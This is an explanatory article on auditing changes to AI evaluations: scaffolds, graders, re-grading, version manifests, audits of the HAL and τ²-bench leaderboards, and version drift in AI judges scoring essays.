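# Auditing changes to AI evaluation criteria and the parties who run evaluations

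## What an AI evaluation consists of and what can change in it

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a task, records what it does, and applies a rule that turns the behaviour into a score or a verdict. The task can be answering a multiple-choice question about chemistry, or finding and repairing a fault in a large program without help. Developers use evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release, and buyers use them to choose between models. Regulators have started to rely on them too. The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk to test those models using standardised protocols (Dave, Truong and colleagues, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026).

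Most readers see the result of an AI evaluation as a single line with a model's name, a test's name and a percentage. That percentage depends on many choices, which people keep revising. They may correct a wrong answer in the key, let the model do more work before answering, or switch to a newer grading program. Auditing such changes means establishing what changed, who changed it and how much the change affected the result, which requires a list of the evaluation's parts.

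### The six components

The model build is the exact version of the model under test. A product name rarely identifies it. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results and had to reconcile labels such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" before they could compare anything. Even a precise version number doesn't fully specify what was tested, because the company that hosts a model may run it with compressed weights or a shorter context length. Different hosts can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

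Besides the build, the operating conditions are the instructions, the tools, the safeguards, the computing environment and the budget of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). A model that acts as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal, also needs a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control loop that let it do so. The harness is the software that runs the whole test. It presents the items, runs the model, calls the grader and stores the results. Some authors say "harness" where others say "scaffold". *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this, and shows how much the scaffold can affect scores. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% under a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% under Claude Code, a coding agent from the model's own developer, Anthropic. That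 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of six leading models tested under SEAL.

A scaffold can affect evaluation results because it can take decisions away from the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a range of set-ups. At one end, the scaffold performs every critical step, the model only fills in slots, and different models get the same score. At the other end, the model does everything, including recovering from faults, and scores differ widely between models. The paper concludes that "a number quoted without its scaffolding level is not interpretable."

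The test items are the questions or tasks. A benchmark is a nominally fixed set of items with a rule for scoring them, though maintainers do reword ambiguous questions and drop broken ones. Even unedited items can lose their meaning. If the questions leak into a model's training data, the model may score higher than it would on unseen questions.

The grader scores each answer. It can be code, a person, or an AI judge. An AI judge is a language model that marks another model's work, usually against a rubric (a written description of what earns each mark). An evaluation criterion is any rule that turns behaviour into a score or verdict, such as a rubric, a reference answer or a pass mark. Graders make mistakes that look like failures by the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".

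If the evaluator has kept the model's answers, it can re-grade them, which means scoring them again under changed criteria without rerunning the model. Inspect, the open-source evaluation software documented in UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, has a command for re-grading. By default the command adds the new scores beside the old ones, but the user can choose to overwrite the old scores, which removes them from the file. Publishing a new value for an earlier result while keeping the old value visible is a restatement.

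The decision rule then turns graded answers into a headline figure, and sometimes turns that figure into a verdict. If a model succeeds at a task 75% of the time and gets three tries, Anthropic calculates its chance of succeeding on all three at about 42%. Its chance of succeeding at least once is about 98%. All three percentages describe the same behaviour, and a benchmark could reasonably report any of them. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, ranked the 54 models on HELM Lite, a public leaderboard with ten tests, by average score and then by each model's worst score. The two top-five lists had no model in common.

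Several large developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Its decision rules include capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or make a decision. Raising a threshold can change a model's classification from dangerous to not dangerous even if its scores stay the same.

The last component is the evaluator, the organisation or person who runs the evaluation and is responsible for its result. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is aimed at developers, companies that deploy AI, and third-party evaluators. A third-party evaluator is neither the model's developer nor owned by it. It may still have a conflict of interest if it takes money from the companies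 whose models it tests, as Dave and colleagues note. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation had reported on the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. This count doesn't separate the evaluator's influence from differences in set-up or chance, so it is better evidence that results differ than that evaluators are biased.

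A score depends on all six components together. To compare two scores, one must know how the other components differed, but they need not be identical. NAAIMES sensibly recommends that grading always be the same across the models being compared. It allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may greatly reduce another's performance.

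### Why people change an evaluation

There are honest reasons to change a test, most obviously to fix an error. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found that some tasks in its own benchmark had instructions to reach a stated score but a grader that required a higher one. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instructions lost marks, while models that ignored the stated goal did better.

Items also become too easy. Once a model solves every solvable item, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer measure improvement, so its maintainers add harder items. Scores then drop even though no model has become worse.

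A developer may also move a threshold because its view of the risk has changed, even if nothing is wrong with the test. For example, it may learn that a skill it thought harmless helps attackers, or that a skill it feared adds little to what a search engine offers.

Some changes come from convenience or pressure. A team may switch to a cheaper AI judge when it can no longer afford an expensive one. After a rival releases a model, a pass mark that once seemed prudent may start to seem too strict.

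A published score doesn't show why it changed. A six-point rise is equally consistent with a corrected answer key and a lenient new judge. A change can also have more than one reason. Suppose a benchmark of 100 items has ten wrong reference answers, of which five deny the model a mark it deserved and five give it a mark it didn't deserve. Correcting all ten leaves the score unchanged. A team that checks only the items its model failed will find and correct only the first five, gaining five points, and it can defend each correction. An outsider has to know which items the team inspected, and when, to see the problem.

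One remedy is pre-registration, which means fixing and dating the test plan and criteria before anyone sees results. It rarely appears in public reports. Reuel and colleagues compiled records on 635 benchmarks, and the field for a link to a pre-registered plan was empty in all of them.

### Who can be held responsible

The word "evaluator" covers several jobs that different people often do. The criterion's owner makes the final decision on what counts as a right answer or a pass. Someone edits the criterion, and someone, ideally another person, approves the edit. Others may run the test, grade the answers, and publish the result. If a program grades the answers, someone has to choose and configure it.

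*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) observes that whoever maintains a benchmark decides which capabilities it measures, how to weight them, how hard it is and when to retire it. Within a company, responsibility for evaluations can be spread across many teams. Anthropic settled on having dedicated teams own the core testing infrastructure, while subject experts and product teams write most of the tasks and run the evaluations.

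A wrong entry in an answer key shows why the jobs of editing, approving, running and publishing need separate names. The editor made the error and the approver missed it. Suppose they fix it in May, but the person running the test in June still loads the April file. The June result is then wrong because of the run, even though the criterion is correct. If the publisher prints that result beside scores that used the corrected key, readers get a misleading comparison that neither the editor nor the approver caused.

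*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that no single party observes the whole chain. A developer can identify the exact build, the prompts and the scoring rules. A company using the model sees how it behaves in the company's product, but relies on the developer to tell it when the model or its safety layer changes. *EvalCards* (2025) says a report should include a procedure for challenging its claims and name the team responsible for responding.

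Three kinds of record help auditors trace a change. A change record states what changed, when, who made the change, who authorized it, why, and how it affected results. An audit trail is the ordered set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct how a result or decision came about. The term comes from computer security, where NIST's *audit trail* entry defines it as a chronological record from which a transaction can be reconstructed from start to result. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character changes the hash, so anyone who has the item file and the hash from March can check whether the file has changed since then. The change record is still needed to find out who altered the file and why.

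### An invented example: from 62% to 68%

In a hypothetical example, a company tests a model build on a benchmark in March and reports 62%. In June it tests the same build on the same benchmark and reports 68%. Between the tests, the team reworded some faulty items, doubled the token budget and updated the AI judge. The two scores alone don't show how much each change contributed to the six-point rise.

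Banks face the same problem when two forecasts of their credit losses disagree. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe the usual method, called a "walk". The analyst starts from the old set-up, replaces one input with its new version, reruns the forecast, and attributes the change in the result to that input. The analyst then replaces the next input, keeping the earlier replacements, and continues until every input is new. The changes from each step always add up to the total difference between the two forecasts.

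With three changes there are eight possible set-ups. The company already has the first and the last.

| Items | Token budget | AI judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | old | 62 (March) |
| new | old | old | 64 |
| old | new | old | 63 |
| old | old | new | 61 |
| new | new | old | 65 |
| new | old | new | 63 |
| old | new | new | 66 |
| new | new | new | 68 (June) |

The number of points attributed to each change can depend on the order in which the changes are applied. If the items change first, followed by the budget and the judge, the score goes from 62 to 64, then 65, then 68, so the items add two points, the budget one and the judge three. If the judge changes before the budget, the score goes from 62 to 64, then 63, then 68, so the judge subtracts one point and the budget adds five. Both calculations are correct, so a company that wanted to credit the model's use of a larger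 budget, or to play down a lenient judge, could choose the second order.

The cause is an interaction between the judge and the budget. In this example, the new judge gives lower scores than the old one to answers that break off early and higher scores to long, complete ones. Switching to the new judge therefore lowers the overall score under the old budget, when many answers break off, but raises it under the doubled budget, when they finish. The item corrections change the score by two points in any order because they don't interact with the other changes.

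Mei and Lin average each input's contribution over all possible orders, which gives its Shapley value. Here that is two points for the items, three for the budget and one for the judge. Averaging removes the temptation to choose an order, but it hides the interaction between the budget and the judge shown in the table. It is arguably clearer to report that interaction separately: the items add two points, the budget alone adds one, the judge alone subtracts one, and changing the budget and the judge together adds a further four.

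This takes 2<sup>k</sup> − 2 extra runs for k changes, or six for three changes and 62 for six. Re-grading answers reduces how often the model must be run. The company can get the 61 by applying the new judge to the stored March answers, and the 65 by applying the old judge to the stored June answers. The other four scores need only two new runs of the model, each graded by both judges. Since a model's answers vary from run to run, a one-point step may be noise, and the company should repeat each run several times before treating the step as real.

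It must also be possible to run every mixed set-up. If the new judge relies on notes that exist only for the reworded items, it cannot grade the old ones, and Mei and Lin advise treating such dependent inputs as one change. If the old judge was a commercial model that its provider has since withdrawn, the company can fill in that judge's half of the table only with scores it saved.

Suppose instead that nobody recorded the update to the judge. In August, an analyst takes the March set-up, puts in the corrected items, grades with the current judge, and gets 63. The published score was 62, so the corrections seem to have added one point. Doubling the budget then raises the score to 68, a gain of five. The two gains add up to the full six-point rise, but the analyst has credited the corrections with only half their true effect and missed the judge's effect entirely. Re-running the March set-up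 with only the judge changed would produce 61, but the analyst might well attribute the one-point difference from the published score to chance.

Anthropic's own experience has the same shape on a larger scale. Its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research computations. A researcher found rigid grading, ambiguous task descriptions and tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly. After the team had fixed the bugs and moved to a less constrained scaffold, the score was 95%. The account gives no intermediate scores, so a reader cannot divide the 53 points between the repairs and the scaffold. (Public leaderboards have reordered after re-grading alone, as Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found.)

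Most published results omit information that an outsider would need to re-run the evaluation. Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric for the few settings that a re-run needs at minimum, and 96.5% lacked at least one. The limit on output tokens, the setting that the hypothetical company doubled, was missing from 95.6%.

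## Recording changes to test items and grading code

The test items and the grader are the easiest of the six components to track, because both consist mostly of files. A maintainer can give each version of a file a permanent name, and anyone can check a copy against that version's hash. But a benchmark for agents has many files in several places, and editing any of them can change a score.

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 108 tasks in which an agent operates a desktop computer. One task is to file an expense claim by finding the right amount among messy receipts and checking it against emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The agent can use 31 imitation websites for services such as email, banking and team chat, which the maintainers host so that redesigns of real sites don't affect the test. When the agent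 stops, the grader compares the final state of the computer and the websites with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task. Code checks most of them, and AI judges account for 11.5% of the total score.

If a maintainer moves a button on the imitation banking site, some agents may start to fail even though the task's wording and checkpoints stay the same.

### How OSWorld 2.0 records a release

The maintainers' answer is the manifest, a short file that says exactly which versions of everything make up one release. It works as follows:

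1. The maintainers attach a tag, a permanent label for one state of a set of files, to the task data. They attach another to the websites' code and a third to the OSWorld code.
2. They compute hashes of the tasks.
3. They write a manifest that lists the three tags, the task hashes and the machine image for each cloud provider. (A machine image is a snapshot of a computer with its software installed.) The manifest defines a release with a dated name, such as v2026.06.24, the one behind the paper's own results.
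4. If someone finds an error, the maintainers correct it under new tags and write a new manifest. They leave the old tags and the old manifest alone.
5. Whenever someone runs the benchmark, the software stores the release, the tags, the provider, the image and a verification status with the results. These fields separate official results from a developer's trial runs.

Two scores from the same release were produced with the same tasks and grading code. If the releases differ, their manifests show which part changed. Yuan and colleagues advise against comparing scores across releases at all. A manifest, like a hash, still needs a change record to show who approved a change, why, and how far it moved the scores.

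The original OSWorld tracked changes more loosely. In July 2025 its maintainers fixed tasks that users had reported as faulty and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) gave the addresses of the data and the code with the note "same place as before". Someone who downloaded the tasks in June and again in August would have got different tests from the same address. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, warns that continual updates to OSWorld's task instructions make comparisons over time "of uncertain value".

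Release names are useful only when people include them with published scores. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, reports a score of 72.6% on "OSWorld 2.0 (v2026.08.08, offline set, partial score)". The label identifies the release, the subset of tasks and the scoring rule. According to a footnote, the Claude scores beside it come from the official settings, whereas Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading for the figure in its own report on Claude Fable 5.1.

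The 77.9% score is at the top of a public ranking kept by the company Steel.dev. Below it are scores from the offline subset, scores from the June release, and one score from an unstated release. Steel.dev warns readers about these differences in the ranking's notes but still ranks all the scores together. One likely reason for mixing them is cost. Steel.dev puts a full run of Claude Opus 4.7 at about $3,870, so retesting every model after each release would be expensive.

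Storing the version with each run also protects against honest mistakes in the write-up. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The report had described a change to the grading of the BenchCAD benchmark, but the runs behind the published scores did not yet include that change. Saving the grader version with the results would let an outsider catch such a mistake without waiting for the developer to notice it.

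### Deciding which edits need a new version

Some benchmark maintainers publish a maintenance contract, a rule written in advance for which edits require a new version. Releasing a new version for every corrected typo would needlessly make old results incomparable with new ones, but maintainers who decided case by case would be tempted to call an inconvenient change minor.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, give one of the clearest. Their benchmark tests programs that detect malicious "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to give an agent new abilities. It contains 7,505 malicious skills and 2,235 benign ones. The contract covers six kinds of event:

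| Event | What the maintainers must do |
|---|---|
| Clearer documentation or citations | Add a changelog entry and leave data, labels, hashes and splits alone |
| Clarified licence | Update what they distribute, but keep the benchmark's membership |
| Corrected label or content | Issue a new release and recompute the affected hashes, splits and metrics |
| Source dataset added, removed or updated | Issue a new release that states the difference, after a fresh check for duplicates and conflicting labels |
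| Redesigned split or test protocol | Give the protocol a new version and keep the old assignments available |
| New detector on the leaderboard | Record its model, inputs, settings, release, protocol and metrics, with no new data version |

The fourth row matters because the benchmark combines 13 public sources, and a source's description often doesn't match its files. The Skill-Inject paper reports 202 test pairs, but the version that Wang and colleagues downloaded has 319. Another source is listed as having 350 records but contains 347. Wang and colleagues kept what they found, noted the exact version, and did not try to reconstruct the three missing records.

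They also had to make an exception to their own rule that the published text is the tested text. Five malicious skills contained sensitive credentials, which they removed from the public copies. The hashes of those five public files won't match the hashes of the text given to the detectors, and the mismatch would look like tampering if the release notes didn't explain it.

*EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for machine-learning models that detect and locate faults in power grids. Any change to its labels, metrics, rules for which samples count, or split between training and test data requires a new version. Adding a grid or a baseline model may not, since existing results can stay as they are. When a change affects only part of the benchmark, the rest keeps its old version number. Release 1.1.0 therefore contains some test data and results still marked 1.0.0,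 and the owners of those results don't have to rerun anything.

This saves a lot of computing, but it depends on EvEMTBench publishing no overall score, and many benchmarks do publish one. If EvEMTBench averaged all its tasks into one number, a change to a single task would alter that number for every model, and the partial version numbers would be of little use to anyone reading the average.

Under either contract, a maintainer has to recognise that an edit affects scores. That can be hard to see from the edit itself.

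### Half the episodes ungraded: the HAL audit

The best evidence on how grading goes wrong after publication comes from Liu, who reported an audit of two well-kept public leaderboards in September 2026 and corrected some of its figures in November. One is HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on several benchmarks through one shared harness and publishes the full logs. The other is for τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents from the company Sierra. Liu replayed the actions recorded in the published logs, applied the benchmark's own grading rule, and compared the results with the published scores, without running any agents or calling any models. Liu then recomputed the HAL figures with separately written code.

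In TAU-bench Airline, one of HAL's benchmarks, an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models with both Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for this benchmark, and the Generalist, HAL's own all-purpose scaffold. On the 41 tasks that involve the booking database, the Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower, which suggested that an all-purpose agent does much worse on specialised work.

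The gap came from how conversations ended. TAU-bench runs its grader only when an episode formally finishes, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human colleague or the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist often sent a closing message and quit. The simulated customer usually didn't answer with the marker, so the grader never ran and HAL stored a score of zero. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

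When Liu graded the rest by the same rule, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, Tool-Calling's score barely changed, and the two tied overall.

Most of the gain in the corrected figure came from tasks whose correct solution only reads the database. On those tasks, the benchmark passes any episode that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent did nothing useful. Tool-Calling benefits from the same leniency. On tasks that require a change to a booking, the Generalist's score rose from 0.28 to 0.33. That smaller gain is better evidence of hidden skill, because the agent made the required change itself in all 23 newly passing episodes.

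The tie is also an average, and the Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models after the correction, down from eight before it. With OpenAI's o3, for example, its score rose from 0.20 to 0.38, against 0.49 for Tool-Calling. Each model has only 40 to 82 Generalist episodes, so a difference of a few points for a single model may be noise. But the correction moved every comparison in the Generalist's favour, and it reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings among the individual runs.

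This error arose when HAL combined an existing grader with a new scaffold that ended conversations in a way the grader wasn't designed to handle. Nobody had edited the tasks or the grader, so even a perfect manifest would not have revealed it.

A second fault let Liu tell which episodes the grader had reached. To determine what the database should look like, the grader resets it and carries out the reference solution in the same software environment that the agent used. That environment adds every action to one list, which HAL stored as the agent's actions. A copy of the reference solution in the log therefore shows that the grader ran.

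It also means that 68% of the 2,334 public airline logs list steps the agent never took as if it had taken them. In 58 of them, the agent used no tools, yet the log shows the complete correct solution. Anyone who trains a model on these logs, or counts the agent's actions in them, is therefore including steps from the answer key.

This fault also affected Liu's audit. The version published in September looked for the grader's steps only at the end of each log, where they usually appear. In 73 Generalist episodes, the harness had written the agent's closing message after the grader finished, so the grader's steps were in the middle of the log. Liu had counted those episodes as ungraded, and posted a correction on 2 November.

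HAL's cost column also had a fault. When one piece of software passes a request to another, the logging tool records the request twice, and HAL added up the cost of both records. This exactly doubled the token count in 70 of 134 runs, while the count was right in 46. Because only some rows were doubled, the error changes which agents look like good value, whereas doubling every row would have preserved the ranking by cost. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 is listed at $149.98 instead of $74.99, and neither price would look suspicious to a reader.

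### Three re-grades of τ²-bench

τ²-bench has a command for re-grading saved conversations, so that old results stay comparable when the grading code changes. Liu installed four versions of the software and re-graded public files under each, varying the grading code and the task data separately. As a check, Liu's re-grade of Claude Opus 4.5 on the banking test gave 24.74%, exactly the official figure.

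| Test | What changed | What users learned from the release | Effect of re-grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Grading code | A warning that old and new scores are not comparable | 4 of 136 pairwise orderings reversed |
| Airline | Criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | A list of fixes, without a warning | 77 of 800 verdicts flipped |
| Telecom | Nothing intended, but a faulty check built the wrong environment | Nothing about the fault | Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

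The banking re-grade is an example of good practice. The maintainers announced it, warned about comparability, and published leaderboard tables from before and after. They also predicted that the fixes would raise scores, with one possible exception, and Liu found no pass that had become a fail. The ranking still changed because some models gained more than others, and a model can drop in rank this way even if no score falls. Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

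For the airline test, the maintainers listed the task fixes in the release notes but didn't say that the fixes made new scores incomparable with old ones. Liu applied the new criteria to four older files. Scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. Verdicts flipped in both directions and partly cancelled out, so the change in a score understates how many verdicts changed.

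The telecom failure was a bug in the re-grading command. Some telecom conversations come from "solo mode", in which the agent works without a simulated customer and operates the customer's tools itself. The command detects this mode by checking for one agent name. Four files used a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed action that needed them failed. A recent release had made the command more tolerant of old files, so it printed a warning for each failed action and still produced a score. One score fell from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file with the recognised name kept its original score, which isolates the name check as the cause.

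These cases support Liu's view that re-grading is a new measurement with its own possible errors, although it is usually described as an easy way to keep old results usable. Whether maintainers should replace the old scores after re-grading is a separate question, but they should not do so without checking the re-grade.

### Checks that would have exposed the errors

Liu proposes several checks, most of which need only a few lines of code. One is to print the graded fraction beside each leaderboard score. A reader who saw "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have hesitated before drawing any conclusion about all-purpose agents. The practice is rare; *Rollout Cards*, a study Liu cites, examined 50 code repositories and found none that reported failed or skipped runs.

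Every log line should be tagged to show whether the agent, the simulated user or the grader wrote it. The grader should also replay its reference solution in a separate environment, or at least write to a separate list. Both have to be done during the run, because anyone who cleans up an untagged archive later must reconstruct what the grader did. That is easy to get wrong, as Liu did at first when counting 73 of the episodes.

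To calculate costs, the harness should count each response once. It should also print the ratio of the total across all records to the total without duplicates. A ratio of exactly two would indicate that responses were being counted twice.

Each score should be recorded with the versions of the grading code and task data that produced it. OSWorld 2.0 pins versions in a similar way. Doing so would have helped with the airline criteria but not with the telecom files, where the label would have been correct and the score still wrong. The telecom files needed a re-grade diff, a table of every verdict before and after the re-grade. Anyone who looked at such a table would be alarmed to see most passes become fails overnight. Liu also wants the command to stop, not just warn, when too many replayed actions return something different from the original.

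Errata should be distributed with the data. HAL's logs are a frozen archive that people download and copy, and someone who already has the files won't see a notice on a website. Liu suggests that the dataset include a machine-readable file listing each known error, the affected records and the rule for correcting them.

A manifest shows an outsider which code ran, and a graded fraction or a re-grade diff gives some evidence that the code worked as intended.

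### What the maintainers did

Liu reported the three HAL faults on 3 September 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced all of them on their own archive, added notices to the leaderboard on 5 October and replied to Liu on 7 October. On the airline page, they now describe the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers shouldn't compare directly with Tool-Calling's. In another notice, they tell people to strip the reference actions from the logs and warn that some are in the middle of a log. They also acknowledge the double counting on the cost pages and say that it varies between rows.

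That response was quick and candid, but the wrong numbers were still in place on 3 November. The maintainers had not recalculated the costs or altered the archived logs, and they had retired HAL's code repository in July. The notices give no new values, so they fall short of a restatement. A reader learns from them that the Generalist's 0.30 is too low but has to go to Liu for the 0.43.

The τ²-bench maintainers had not replied to Liu's report by 3 November. A volunteer had written a fix for the telecom fault and another change that would count mismatches and let users set a limit, but the maintainers had merged neither. They had already taken one useful step on their own by putting old and new results on separate leaderboard tabs in release 2.0.0, with a warning against comparing them.

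Outside confirmation is therefore stronger for HAL than for τ²-bench. Liu's offline grading also runs without the simulated customer, which is a known weakness. Among episodes that the original grader had reached, it matched the recorded score in 97% of the Tool-Calling agent's but only 84% of the Generalist's. Nearly all the Generalist mismatches were episodes that passed under the original grader but failed in Liu's replay, so the corrected 0.43 is more likely too low than too high.

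The larger limit is that the audit covers only two leaderboards. Liu expects similar faults elsewhere because other benchmarks have the same kinds of parts, such as graders that wait for an ending and logs that several programs write to. The argument is reasonable but gives no estimate of how common the faults are. Liu also grants that none of the faults the audit found changes which generation of models is stronger. They matter for closer comparisons between scaffolds or between models of similar ability.

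### When the results file itself changes

In a third case, outside the two leaderboards, Gilda and Gilda built a 3,700-line harness to compare AI agents on machine-learning research tasks. They had to revise the format of its output files 13 times in five weeks, each time because an analysis they had started needed a field they hadn't been saving.

Adding a field to an output format affects how later programs read the file. For example, an early format might store a single field called "score", and a later one might use that name for the score after a timeout penalty. An analysis script that reads both will put them in one column without raising an error. Gilda and Gilda recommend including a version number in the output format from the first day, so that a script can reject files it can't interpret correctly.

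Their harness also had a fault much like those that Liu found. One part was written in Python and another in Go, and the two used different defaults for the same value. As a result, the harness recorded every crashed script as a success. Neither automated tests nor inspection of the output revealed the fault, which they found only by going through the database.

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake of changing a harness that works correctly. When scores kept stopping at 90.5% of the best known result, the researchers suspected the harness. The ceiling actually came from the AI model's behaviour, because the model chose the same component every time. Changing the harness to remove the ceiling would have introduced an error.

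Gilda and Gilda conclude more broadly that a score is a claim that can expire. They want each result to state the conditions it applies to and a date after which someone should measure again. One reason is that questions can leak into training data, which no manifest or hash can detect. They suggest treating labels from crowd workers as valid for weeks and a controlled study with human raters as valid for months, but they have not tested these periods.

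An expiry date could also encourage people to rerun the same test only to renew it. Gilda and Gilda reply that a fresh run of a weak test would still count as weak evidence, because they cap how much trust each type of evidence can receive. The cap limits exaggerated confidence, but a model that scored well because the questions had leaked would score well again on a repeat run. Renewal should therefore require new items, or at least a check for leakage.

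## AI judges and human raters whose standards shift

A maintainer can hash every file that affects the score when code does the grading, but usually can't when an AI judge does, because the model runs on another company's servers. That company may also replace the model without changing the model's name. Human graders' standards shift too, often because reading the answers gives them a clearer idea of what they are looking for.

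### What identifies an AI judge

To use an AI judge, the harness puts the task, the answer and the rubric into a template called the judge prompt and sends it to a model. The harness then extracts the verdict from the model's reply. The verdict may be a mark, a pass or fail, or a preference between two answers.

A judge model's name may not identify its version, and it doesn't describe how the judge scores answers. *JudgeArena* (2026) describes software that runs several benchmarks with interchangeable judges, and lists the judge each benchmark originally used. For MT-Bench the entry is "gpt-4", with no date. MT-Bench's judge can mark a single answer from 1 to 10, while Arena-Hard's judge writes its own reference answer and then picks one of five verdicts. JudgeArena's default set-up marks each of two answers from 0 to 10, so its scores aren't directly comparable with either benchmark's published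 leaderboard.

The judge prompt can affect scores as much as the model does. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) instructed Gemini 3.1 Pro to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when unsure between two. The average overall score on a set of summaries fell by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 26% of the summaries kept the same score.

An AI judge may not follow its rubric, so a record of the rubric doesn't show which standard the judge applied. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment on 1,000 health conversations in which the researchers reversed the meaning of a rubric criterion and changed nothing else. A judge that followed the rubric should have reversed its verdict every time. The judge tested did so in 16.8% of the pairs for one set of responses and 32.2% for another. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers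 checked them by hand but didn't report an error rate. Badly written reversals may therefore explain some of the failures, but probably not most.

An adequate record of an AI judge includes the dated model version or a hash of its weights, the host and its serving software, the full judge prompt, the rubric, the settings, and the code that extracts the verdict. Evaluators who use a hosted model often can't determine the exact model version or serving software. Many model names are aliases that the host can switch to a new model.

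### Five version changes in essay scoring

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the effect of changing the version. The study used 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam and 1,400 English essays from a 2012 competition. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen served as judges, all hosted on Amazon Bedrock. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis rules before the main data collection, but the only timestamp for them is in Sunkavalli's own files.

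Severity is how far a judge's marks lie, on average, above or below the human marks. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures how well two raters agree on ordered categories:

QWK = 1 − Σ(i − j)²O<sub>ij</sub> / Σ(i − j)²E<sub>ij</sub>

Here O<sub>ij</sub> is the number of essays that the judge put in category i and the human in category j, and E<sub>ij</sub> is the number expected by chance. A disagreement of two categories counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

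On the Portuguese essays, which have a maximum mark of 1,000, the five version changes had these effects:

| Change of judge | Severity, old to new | Shift in points | QWK, old to new | 90% interval for change in QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 to −56 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 to −189 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
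| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 to −147 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 to −23 | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | +30 to −40 | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

Rounding accounts for the one-point discrepancies. All five shifts were larger than chance would produce, and they went in different directions, even within one family of models.

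Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which severity would shift while QWK stayed within 0.02 of its old value. The prediction failed for all five pairs. Agreement clearly changed in four of them, and the result for Llama was inconclusive.

The severity column suggests why, since QWK rose when the new version marked closer to the human average and fell when it marked further away. Llama went from about 30 points too generous to about 40 points too harsh, which left it about as far from the human marks as before. A team that tracked only agreement could easily have missed this 71-point change, so the failed prediction is a weak reason to rely on agreement to detect such changes.

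A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its average mark fall by 133 points with no change in its students. Calibrating each version against 100 human-marked essays almost exactly cancelled that drop, but calibrated judges still made many errors. With a pass mark of 600, the original Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Calibration cut that to 10% but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. Each human mark here is a single score from an essay-correction website, so some of these errors may be the website's.

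The study also used canaries, which are fixed test prompts that an evaluator repeats to check whether a model has changed. Every judge was due to mark the same 12 essays three times during data collection, at the setting that minimises random variation. Within hours, all 12 canary requests to Sonnet 4 failed because the provider had classed the model as a legacy version and cut off access. Any program calling the model would have hit the same error. Canaries are meant to detect the harder case, in which a model keeps answering but marks differently, and Sunkavalli reports no such case.

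### When the evaluator holds the weights

A new version on a hosting service can change both the weights and the serving software, so it can be unclear which one changed a judge's scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this uncertainty by using open-weight models and fixing each version by its hash. They had old and new versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral-Small grade the same machine-learning research proposals.

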